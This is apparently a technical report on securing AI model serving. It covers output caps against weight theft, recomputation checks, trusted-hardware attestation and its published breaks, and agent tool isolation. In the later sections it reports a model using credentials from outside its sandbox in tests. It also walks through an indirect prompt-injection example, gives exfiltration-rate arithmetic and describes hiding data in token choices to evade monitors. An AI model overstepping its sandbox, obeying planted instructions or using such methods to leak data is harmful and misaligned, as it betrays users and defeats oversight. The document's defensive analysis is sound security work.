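An output limit works because weights are far larger than most things worth stealing. The basic calculation is:

- time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ bandwidth the thief can use

The example service's answers, at four bytes per token, come to 1.6 megabits a second (Mbit/s). Suppose the provider caps the enclave's output at 2 Mbit/s, a quarter more than the answers need. The weights are 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits, so sending them out at that rate would take 4 million seconds, about 46 days.

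That assumes the thief uses the entire link, which would stop every customer from getting answers, and someone would notice within minutes. A more careful thief would use a fraction of it. The table shows how the time changes with the share of the link used and other assumptions.

| Assumption | Usable bandwidth | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Thief uses the whole cap | 2 Mbit/s | 46 days |
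| Thief uses only the spare quarter | 0.4 Mbit/s | 231 days |
| Thief uses a tenth of the cap | 0.2 Mbit/s | 463 days |
| Thief uses the whole cap and first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size | 2 Mbit/s | 12 days |
| Each of the 20 replicas has its own 2 Mbit/s exit | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| Replicas add 196 bytes of formatting to each token | 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| Service has 100 times the traffic | 200 Mbit/s | 11 hours |
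| Service has 100 times the traffic and the thief uses a tenth of the cap | 20 Mbit/s | 4.6 days |

A thief can compress model weights more than a provider would, because the thief can accept a copy that works slightly less well than the original. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that such compression makes theft much more practical. Its proposed defences include limiting transfers inside the data centre between the servers that hold weights and those that send answers to users.

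Parallel exits are easier to fix. Every replica has all the weights, so a thief who controls all 20 can take a different twentieth from each. The cap therefore has to apply to the enclave's total output, including the management network, log collection and backups. A 2 Mbit/s cap on answers does not protect the weights if a monitoring link carries 10 Gbit/s, because a thief could copy them out through that link in 13 minutes.

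When a gateway streams an answer, it typically wraps each small piece of text in labels and punctuation that can be many times longer than the text itself. The bandwidth cap can stay at 2 Mbit/s if the replicas send bare tokens and the gateway adds this wrapping outside the enclave. If the replicas add it themselves, the cap has to leave room for it.

### When the output is as large as the weights

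Thiergart and colleagues openly acknowledge that the cap depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Where that isn't true, they write, an organisation needs other controls. The assumption is fairly safe in their own setting, because most of the output of an internal research system can stay inside.

The premise holds less well for a public service. The example service sends out 17 GB of text a day, so its output equals the size of its weights every 58 days. At 100 times the traffic, this would take 14 hours. The cap therefore becomes less effective as a service gains customers, because its output grows while its weights stay the same size. Small models and models that produce images are also hard to protect this way. A 10 GB model would pass through the 2 Mbit/s cap in 11 hours, and if one request in 100 returned a 1 MB picture, pictures alone would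 take up 8 Mbit/s.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt predicted that a company's best model would generate perhaps as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, and probably not more than a few orders of magnitude more. He reasoned that a company expecting to generate far more than that would do better to spend more on training. The example service reaches one token per parameter after 231 days. After two years it has sent out 12.6 TB of text, almost 13 times the size of its weights, so the cap can only slow a thief down.

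One reply is to send less. Greenblatt suggests keeping a weak model, one that the company could afford to lose, on both sides of the boundary:

1. The gateway passes a prompt into the enclave with a short identifier.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. The weak model inside predicts each token, and the enclave sends only the information needed to correct its predictions.
4. The weak model outside makes the same predictions, applies the corrections and recovers the exact answer.

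A token that the weak model predicts confidently takes up almost no bandwidth. Greenblatt thought that 0.1 bits per token might be possible, though he stressed his uncertainty. Even at 1 bit per token, the example's answers would total 0.4 TB over two years, less than the size of the weights. The provider could then set a lifetime limit on outgoing data that is too low for a thief to extract an uncompressed copy of the weights. This requires running a second model outside the enclave for every answer.

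*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a design in which only a less capable model, at the gateway, writes to the customer. That model sends questions to the most capable model, which replies in a limited number of bits. This saves the most bandwidth, but customers would be talking mainly to the weaker model.

Providers can also keep intermediate work inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning before its answer leaves, and Greenblatt suggests generating several candidate answers inside and releasing only the best.

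The provider can also compare the amount of data leaving the enclave with the number of tokens the gateway has billed. Extra traffic would stand out quickly, since even 1% of the example's output is 173 MB a day. But a thief could leave the totals unchanged by replacing real answers with stolen data, which an accomplice with a tenant's account could collect. At the average tenant's 125 tokens a second, one account would need 63 years to collect the weights, even if every byte it received were stolen data. Limits on each tenant therefore help here too, though not against a thief who alters every tenant's answers.

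### Checking answers by recomputing them

The provider can check for altered answers by rerunning the same prompts on a machine it trusts. Models choose tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a *seed*, so a second run with the same seed should produce nearly the same text. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) record each prompt, answer and seed, then have an isolated server recheck a random sample. Rechecking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the model can process all the answer's tokens at once.

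The two runs don't match perfectly because accelerators round their results, and the rounding depends on details such as which other requests are in the batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. A thief can hide data in these choices, for example by choosing one token for a 0 and the other for a 1.

Rinberg and colleagues estimate how plausible each token is given the sampling seed, and flag the implausible ones. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this left a thief less than 0.5% of the output's capacity for smuggling out weights, with false alarms on under 1% of tokens. In the example, a 200-fold slowdown would extend the theft from 46 days to 25 years, or from 11 hours to three months. The result depends on demanding conditions. The thief must have no side channel, must not control the checking server or the log, and must be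 unable to predict which answers the server will check.

A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), raises doubts about how well this works as an alarm. In tests of four models, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatched token. When set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, the earlier method missed every attack by a thief who couldn't see the seed and raised false alarms on all the honest traffic in the same test.

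Their own method collects evidence over many answers. It gives more weight to mismatches where the choice between tokens wasn't close, since rounding rarely explains those, and it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. It caught every thief who couldn't see the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can change only the tokens where the choice was closest, and some of these attacks went undetected for all 250 answers in the test. On one model, the thief hid 0.03 bits per token this way.

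At that rate, the example's weights would take 167 years to leak, or 20 months at 100 times the traffic. However, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 17 answers. Recomputation therefore protects weights well but small secrets poorly, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote both papers, but they report experiments on openly available models and don't describe a system that Anthropic uses.

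The cap has the same weakness, because a 1 MB document describing how a company trains its models would pass through a 2 Mbit/s link in four seconds. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues propose separate levels of protection for such knowledge. They think protecting it from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on staff travel and communication.

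### What leaves with permission

An attacker who has taken over the data centre may not need to steal the weights. Greenblatt notes that such an attacker could run the model there, without monitoring. This is probably less harmful than a stolen copy, because the provider can end it by regaining control of the machines.

An ordinary customer can use *distillation* to reproduce much of the behaviour that makes a model valuable, without breaking in. The customer sends many prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model isn't a copy of the weights, and it may be poor at anything the prompts didn't cover, but the customer can run it without the provider's safeguards.

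An output limit can't stop a competitor from collecting the model's answers, because the service exists to send them. A billion tokens of answers come to 4 GB, or 0.4% of the size of the weights. A tenant with average use would collect that many in 93 days without exceeding any limit, and ten such accounts would take just over nine days. Recomputing the answers wouldn't raise an alarm either, since every answer is genuine.

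The provider has to look for distillation at the gateway, where it can see each tenant's requests. It can limit each tenant's volume, verify customers' identities, and look for accounts that together cover a subject too systematically for normal use. All three measures require judgement, and a patient competitor can stay below any threshold. Removing the model's reasoning from its answers probably helps more, because a model trained on the reasoning can learn how to reach the answers as well as the answers themselves. Removing it also saves bandwidth at the enclave's boundary, though some customers want to see the reasoning.

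## Excluding the infrastructure operator with attested hardware

An output limit protects the example provider's weights from theft over the network. It does much less against the company that runs the data centre, whose staff can replace firmware, read a host's memory with administrative tools or open the machine's case. The map of the example service shows no enforcement point at this trust boundary. The provider wants to run its 20 replicas on those machines without the administrators seeing the weights or the law firm's contract.

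A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The processor encrypts the memory, disables debugging tools and can produce a signed attestation of the code running inside. Most TEEs for model serving are confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the host software that runs it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects single programs.

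### Hiding the weights and hiding the prompts

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping the model confidential and keeping the data confidential as independent goals, so a service can achieve one without the other. The weights are easier to keep confidential than the data because they move only from storage to a replica, and only the replica needs to read them.

Components other than the replicas also handle prompts. In the example, the gateway reads the law firm's request to check its size, filter its content and count its tokens. If the gateway runs on an ordinary host in the rented data centre, an administrator can read the contract there, however secure the replicas are. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a sketch of the company's own plans, an API server also decrypts each request, processes it and encrypts it again for the machines that run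 the model, so it needs as much protection as they do.

Alternatively, the law firm's program can encrypt the contract so that only the TEE running the model can decrypt it. This prevents the provider's staff, as well as the data-centre company, from reading the contract, but the gateway can no longer run any check that depends on the text.

### From start-up to answer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design of June 2025 works in this order:

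1. The model owner encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. A key service holds the decryption key.
2. As the machine starts, security hardware records a hash of the boot process, the operating system and the serving program. These hashes are the *measurements*.
3. The TEE generates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurements and the public key.
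4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list that the model owner has approved.
5. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the TEE's public key and sends it. The host relays this message but can't open it.
6. The TEE decrypts the weights and loads them onto the accelerators.
7. The customer's program checks an attestation document in the same way, encrypts its prompt with the public key in it, and receives an encrypted answer.

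The temporary key pair prevents an administrator from obtaining the weights' key by copying a genuine attestation document from an approved machine and presenting it from another. A machine that lacks the private key cannot use the reply.

The accelerator needs its own attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) uses TDX to attest the virtual machine and a separate NVIDIA report to attest the accelerator. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both attestations in one step.

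This design also shrinks the secret a thief needs. The key to 1 TB of weights may be only 32 bytes long, so an attacker who has already copied the encrypted file can get the key past any output limit. A provider that relies on such a limit should therefore keep the encrypted file inside the restricted zone too, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design allows it to be kept in less secure storage.

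### Where to keep the key

The most convenient place for the key is the cloud company's own key service, in an account that belongs to the model owner, because some of these services can already check attestation documents. But an attacker who takes over one of the model owner's cloud administrator accounts can decrypt the weights without compromising a TEE. They find the encrypted weights in storage, look up which key encrypted them, add themselves to that key's access policy and ask the service to decrypt. The cloud company, one of the parties the design is supposed to exclude, could also bypass the policy.

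Running the key service on the model owner's own machine prevents the policy-edit attack, but the owner then has to build the service, protect its connection to the data centre and verify attestation documents correctly. A verification error could release the key to a malicious program.

The key service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never exists outside it. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service would have to hold the key in encrypted memory and always keep at least one copy of itself running, or the key would be lost.

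For the example provider, a key service on its own premises is probably the best compromise. Someone has to remove old versions from the service's list of approved measurements. Otherwise an attacker can start a retired version with a known flaw, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw. A provider that updates its engine every week and never removes old versions would still approve about 50 of them after a year.

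### Connecting a measurement to source code

Nobody can tell from a hash what a program does. Letting every party review the source code doesn't fully solve this, because the hardware measures the compiled program. The company that compiles the code, or an intruder on its build server, could add a few instructions that copy out the weights. Reviewers would find nothing wrong in the source, and the attestation would still be valid.

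A *reproducible build* always produces an identical file from the same source. The model owner, the data-centre company and the law firm can each compile the program and compare its hash with the one in the attestation document. Every stage must be reproducible, including the packaging after compilation, since even a timestamp in one file would change the hash. If this isn't feasible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or adopting a build that independent experts have already checked.

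A serving engine is hard to protect this way because it has millions of lines of code and changes constantly. Anthropic plans to leave most of its inference server outside the trusted part. A small trusted loader decrypts data, runs programs on the accelerator and returns encrypted results. It accepts only programs signed by the company's build server, which means that several engineers have reviewed them. Anthropic expects the data to stay confidential whatever the rest of the system does. This requires that no sequence of signed programs can leak data, which is the same problem the SL5 draft left open for weight enclaves.

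### What lies inside, and what outsiders can check

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture puts the whole serving engine inside a confidential virtual machine, the opposite of Anthropic's approach. Cohere, which sells access to its own models, does the same in its Model Vault Encrypted service. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone, runs on servers with Apple's own chips.

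| Design | Inside the boundary | What outsiders can verify | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | Serving engine, prompts, KV cache, request metadata, accelerator | Signed files and measurements; source code if the parties agree to share it | The processor and accelerator makers; whoever runs the key service |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Inference server, prompts and answers, NVIDIA accelerator | Open-source build process, container images and policy, against attested measurements | Closed-source firmware and virtual devices; Intel's attestation service |
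| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's servers and their software | Published parts of the source code; a research environment | Apple's chips; that the running software matches the published source |

In NVIDIA's approach, the parties can reach agreement without reading each other's proprietary code. For deployments that need high assurance, NVIDIA suggests source review or reproducible-build evidence. The approach suits a model provider and a bank that have a contract, but it gives the bank's customers little to check.

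Cohere's *Security Model* describes a setup in which the customer's program encrypts each request with a key that comes from inside the trusted execution environment, and sends nothing if attestation fails. Cohere lists itself among the parties that can't read the prompts. The operator can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they call.

As of late 2025, neither Apple nor Meta, which runs a similar service for WhatsApp called Private Processing, had fully reproducible builds. Trail of Bits, a security company that reviewed Meta's service, rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem because a tiny change to one program could create a back door. At that time, Google had published an audit summary for its Private AI Compute service but no source code.

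To protect against attacks on individual machines, Apple takes the unusual step of sending requests through relays run by other companies. The relays hide who sent each request, so an attacker who has compromised one server can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. Cohere gives each customer dedicated machines, which protects against other tenants but may also let a dishonest operator identify exactly which machine to attack.

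### Attacks that need only an administrator's access

Researchers broke several of these protections in 2025 and 2026. The access an attacker needs matters most here, because the data-centre company already has a great deal of it.

| Attack | Access needed | Result | Vendor response and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | A device on the memory connection of an older (DDR4) server | Theft of SGX attestation keys | Outside Intel's threat model |
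| TEE.fail, October 2025 | The same on a current (DDR5) server, plus control of the host | Forged Intel attestation; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Outside both vendors' threat models; no fix |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Administrator's control of an AMD host | Attacker's code runs inside the virtual machine | Main updates released in July and October 2025 |
| Five flaws in Intel TDX, February 2026 | Mostly control of the hypervisor | One flaw gives full control of a virtual machine | Intel fixed all five |
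| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of an AMD host's start-up firmware | Access to protected memory; forged attestation | Main server updates released in November and December 2025 |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access, then control of the host | Forged Intel attestation; more limited effect on AMD | Outside both vendors' threat models; no simple patch |

Fabricked is a software attack that a dishonest operator could use to bypass AMD's SEV-SNP protections. An AMD security processor keeps a table of who may access each page of memory. Malicious start-up firmware can leave the processor's memory routing unlocked, then divert the writes that set up this table (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The security processor reports success even though the table is not ready. The attack worked every time, and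 according to the researchers' paper, *Fabricked* (2026), none of SEV-SNP's own mechanisms detects it.

Vendors patch flaws of this kind, often before the public hears of them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the version numbers that patched machines report in their attestation documents, so a key service can refuse any machine that reports a lower one. Intel planned a similar process for the flaws in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) quotes one of StackWarp's discoverers, who advises operators to consider an extra precaution, turning off hyperthreading (running two streams of instructions on one processor core) for virtual machines with high integrity requirements.

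Version checks are reliable only if the machine's signature is genuine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts a root secret, the seed for the key that signs attestation reports. Someone with that seed could presumably sign a report falsely stating that a machine is fully patched.

### Attacks that need a hand inside the server

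*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) exploits a weakness in server processors' memory encryption, which always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way. The researchers spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts to build a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records what passes. When Intel's attestation software signs something, it fills a table in a known order, then looks up entries according to successive pieces of a secret number used only for that signature. The researchers matched the encrypted lookups with the encrypted table to recover this number, then used it and the signature to calculate the signing key.

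With the key, they could sign attestation documents for machines that had no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The data-centre company could therefore extract a key from one vulnerable server, forge a report, collect the weights' key and decrypt the weights on an ordinary machine, all without compromising the machines that run the example's replicas.

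The processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date, so old data still decrypts correctly. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small board, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes selected writes disappear. The board causes an error on the connection to the memory module, so that the module discards the write, and blocks the signal that would alert the processor.

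On Intel TDX, trusted firmware clears each new page table (the record of which memory belongs to which virtual machine) by writing empty entries to it. If DDRop drops those writes, entries the attacker left there earlier remain in force, and the attacker's virtual machine can reach any address. In TDX's default mode, the researchers could switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that the researchers then restored the original data, so the victim showed no sign of tampering.

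TDX also has a stronger, optional integrity mode that prevents the debug attack. However, an attacker can still overwrite the measurement of their own virtual machine so that it passes attestation as the approved one. This is just as bad for the example provider, because the key service would send the weights' key to the attacker's machine.

AMD and Intel generally leave physical attacks for others to prevent. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans to mitigate TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps such attacks out of scope. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports the same response to DDRop. AMD has made at least one exception, describing fixes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* for a different physical attack that it also considers outside its threat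 model. But updates can't replace the memory encryption itself. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the encryption engine in current processors with microcode, and Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek writes that software and firmware can't fix Battering RAM either.

This leaves a gap because the infrastructure operator, the party that customers most want to exclude, has physical access by definition. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, says that the technology should make attacks on a running TEE uneconomic. Having to buy a $159 board would hardly deter an attacker seeking the weights of a leading model.

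With TEEs, a dishonest operator still has to plant a device rather than type a command, and ordinary physical security might catch that. Apple takes X-ray and optical scans of its server boards during manufacture and checks samples again after deployment. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to listed processors in places known to be secure. This would stop a stranger with a hacked server at home, but not the data-centre company, which has physical access to the listed processors. The example provider would therefore still need cameras, inspections or its own guards.

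Side channels are a less well understood threat. Generating an answer token by token produces a regular pattern of memory accesses that another tenant on the same machine might be able to observe. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, nobody has systematically studied what these patterns reveal when a language model runs inside a TEE.

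### Speed and the choice of accelerator

The protection itself adds fairly little overhead. *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites 4% to 8% for NVIDIA's H100 under specific workloads, in line with the modest slowdown of GIFT-CC. The example provider would need one or two extra replicas to make up for it.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the slowdown from this protection mainly to encrypted data transfers between the host and the accelerator, plus a delay each time the host starts a program on the accelerator. Relatively little data has to cross that link once the weights are loaded, so the protection slows steady serving less than frequent changes of model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier tests that fit this explanation, in which unprotected machines swapped models faster.

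The choice of accelerator matters more for a large model. The H100 encrypts its link to the host but not its own memory or its direct links to other accelerators, so traffic between protected accelerators has to go through the host. This is a serious obstacle for the example's model, which needs more than eight accelerators. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation also encrypts the memory and the direct links.

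In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Jang found from public documents that only NVIDIA's accelerators had their own trusted execution environment (TEE). AMD's Instinct chips can join a TEE on the main processor through an encrypted link. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips had no equivalent memory encryption on the chip. Jang concludes that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre that holds them. This matters to companies such as Anthropic that serve their models on several kinds of chip.

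Anthropic's loader is a response to this problem, since it can work with accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. The company accepted that, until hardware improved, it would rely on its compute providers for physical security and the hypervisor, so the operator is not yet excluded on those machines.

The security of even a well-protected accelerator depends on the CPU beside it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, points out that the confidential virtual machine can fully configure the accelerator. An attacker who breaks TDX or SEV-SNP may therefore gain control of the accelerator too.

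### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies code but doesn't show that the code is free of flaws. At NEAR AI, the attacker who got in through SGLang could have observed requests in the company's confidential mode. A measurement taken at start-up wouldn't reveal such an intrusion, because the machine had started with the approved software, and that software contained the vulnerability.

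An attestation of the software may not identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that works with many models, so its measurement is the same whichever weights it loads. A customer worried about being served a cheaper model would need the attestation document to also include a hash of the weights.

Attestation does not necessarily show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine without the customer noticing, because the protocol checks the server's software but not its location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.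 The problem affects Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

### Screening requests that the provider can't read

If nobody at the provider can read the prompts, the provider cannot check them for misuse. The gateway's content filter stops working, and the provider loses much of its ability to detect accounts that are copying the model. Human review, which some model providers require as a condition of access, becomes impossible.

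The usual reply is that software can do the screening inside the protected area. Meta runs a separate model in a TEE to check whether its service's summaries meet the company's standards. Anthropic has suggested a stricter arrangement in which a safety classifier must sign each request before the loader runs it. The classifier would read the law firm's contract without any person reading it.

Like the gateway's filter, such a classifier can miss a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests unless it keeps a history of each customer's requests. A TEE can store that history, but then the service is retaining data that customers did not want it to keep.

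Classifiers also make mistakes, and people have to investigate the serious cases. OpenAI has described a future version of ChatGPT in which automated systems would detect problems and pass only the most serious, such as threats to someone's life, to a small group of vetted reviewers. In the example service, sending one request in 10,000 to reviewers would expose 864 requests a day. Customers would have to trust that the provider won't widen the criteria later.

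Attestation can help with that if the criteria are part of the measured software. Any change would then alter the measurement, and customers who check it would notice. But a provider has good reason to keep its classifier secret, since an attacker with a copy could test prompts against it until one got through. If the provider loads the classifier in encrypted form, as it does the main model, customers can tell from a hash that the classifier has changed, but not what it now sends to the reviewers.

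## Isolating the tools and code that a model runs

As long as the example service only writes text, a manipulated answer has no effect until a person acts on it. Suppose the law firm wants the model to search the firm's files, fetch web pages, and run Python code to check the figures in a contract. The model's output then becomes a request that another component may carry out before any lawyer reads it.

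### From an answer to an action

A tool call takes four steps:

1. The firm's request lists the available tools and the arguments each one takes.
2. The model writes a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a search for "indemnity clause".
3. A program outside the model, the *orchestrator*, reads this text and runs the tool.
4. The orchestrator adds the result to the *context*, the text the model works from, and the model continues.

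This loop can run many times before the firm gets its answer. The serving engine still only produces tokens, and the danger comes from step 3. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something as a tool invocation, so even a search needs authorisation.

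Many orchestrators connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced in late 2024. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, explain that under this protocol the model never connects directly to a data source. The application that hosts the model turns the model's text into a formal message and can refuse to send it, which makes the application the enforcement point. Often its only check is to ask a person for approval.

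The three tools add five crossings to the map of the example service:

| New crossing | Content | Distrusted party | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to orchestrator | Tool calls | Anyone whose text is in the context | Orchestrator's check of each call |
| Orchestrator to document store | Searches | Users who may not see every file | Permission filter in the search |
| Orchestrator to code sandbox | Programs and their input files | Anyone whose text is in the context | Limits on the sandbox's files and processes |
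| Sandbox to internet | Downloads, and anything the code sends | The code in the sandbox | Outbound proxy |
| Tools to context | Web pages, files, program output | The authors of that content | None |

### One sequence of tokens

The last row describes the unguarded boundary inside the prompt, where all text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where the developer's instructions end and a retrieved page begins, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has only a trained tendency to respect them.

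In a *prompt injection* attack, someone with no authority to instruct the model exploits this gap by writing text that changes what it does. In a direct injection, a user overrides the developer's instructions. In an indirect one, an outsider plants instructions in something the model will read later. For example, the other side in a negotiation could send the law firm a contract with instructions in white type for the model to find the client's lowest acceptable price in the firm's files, then fetch a web address containing that price. The other side runs the website, so it can read the price in its logs without ever having had an account with the service.

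The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and suggests a similarity to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. In the 2025 NCSC article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C calls that comparison dangerous. Developers solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from everything before it. David C concludes that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

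*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented in models that process all text in the same way and don't enforce a separation between instructions and data. Part of the reason is that finite training can't cover the unlimited ways to rephrase an instruction. Successful attacks can still become rare, and they have. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 through a web browser failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a more general test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

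Those figures are still too high to rely on the defences alone. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of 2% could easily have produced the same result. Attackers also adapt. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that defeated all 12 defences it tested, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts on Claude Opus 4.7. If one in 100 of the example's requests contained an injection and 0.1% of those worked, the service would carry out 86 attacks a day.

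### Authorising each call outside the model

A model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is following, so another component has to decide what it may do. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The accelerator programs in the Alice and Bob attack were also confused deputies, but they were ordinary software, which engineers can repair. With a language model, engineers have to assume that some injections will succeed and limit the harm with safeguards that don't depend on a model.

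The orchestrator can check each tool call itself or pass the call through a separate service that does. Surapani and colleagues argue that the check should establish whether the user delegated this particular action. A valid credential doesn't establish that. If a lawyer asks for a summary of a contract, the orchestrator should refuse a call that emails the contract to someone, even though the lawyer is allowed to send email.

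Complete mediation requires this check at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that if a system decides permissions only at start-up, an attacker who later takes over a component can exploit the old "allow" decision. The agencies also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of a law firm's work.

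David C recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule comes from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the orchestrator would withdraw access to the firm's files once the model has read a web page that anyone could have written. This is safe, but inconvenient for a lawyer who wants to compare a contract with a template from the web.

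A design called CaMeL, which Zhou and colleagues include in their review, gives up less. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to fulfil it. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't choose tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. A sentence planted in the untrusted text can still spoil a summary, but it can't add a step to the program. However, the system can't handle a request such as "do whatever this letter asks", because the steps would depend on the letter.

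These checks would still be necessary even if developers completely solved prompt injection. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that websites still needed logins and access control after SQL injection was solved.

### A disposable sandbox with nothing to steal

The provider can't review every program that the model writes, so it should treat all of them as hostile. The danger can come from the model itself as well as from an attacker. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

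The first step is to run the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that the provider creates for one session and then deletes. Without deletion, an injection can survive in saved files, and Anthropic warns that it takes effect every time the model loads them. The sandboxes should run on different machines from the replicas, outside the weight enclave, so that code that escapes isn't on a machine that holds the weights. If one in ten of the example's requests runs code and each session lasts a minute, the provider needs 600 sandboxes at a time.

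Files can also carry an attack out of the sandbox. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, describes the risk of a program outside the sandbox reading what a coding agent wrote inside it. A shortcut in a permitted folder can also point outside that folder, so the sandbox has to work out where the shortcut leads before it checks whether the path is allowed.

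The second step is to keep credentials out of the sandbox. If the code needs data from the firm's document system, it can send a request to a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds the password and forwards the request. Malicious code can't steal the password but can still send requests through the proxy that use it, so the proxy has to limit where it sends each credential. Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, keeps credentials outside the sandbox this way. But until a fix on November 30, 2026, changes to a third-party add-on could expose keys to destinations that the developer hadn't approved, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*.

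The third step is to block all outbound traffic by default and list the exceptions. Code that only checks the figures in a contract needs no exceptions. The component that enforces the list is also a target. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let code send data to unapproved destinations.

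The fourth step is to give each session its own token for the few services it needs. The token identifies the tenant and the user, lists the permitted functions, and expires when the session ends. The law firm's API key would be too broad, since it works for everything the firm may do. The provider can also revoke one session's token without locking out the firm's other lawyers.

A token can also limit the whole session, for example to 50 documents. Without such a limit, an attacker could make the model read the firm's entire archive through calls that are each permitted. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on accumulated access as one of the main gaps in existing systems.

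### Checking document permissions before retrieval

A typical search tool splits the firm's files into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. This ranks passages by relevance, but the top result may belong to another tenant or to a case the lawyer isn't allowed to see.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, describe a retrieval system for many tenants that returns a passage only if it meets two conditions:

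- relevance(query, passage) > threshold
- policy(user, passage) = permit

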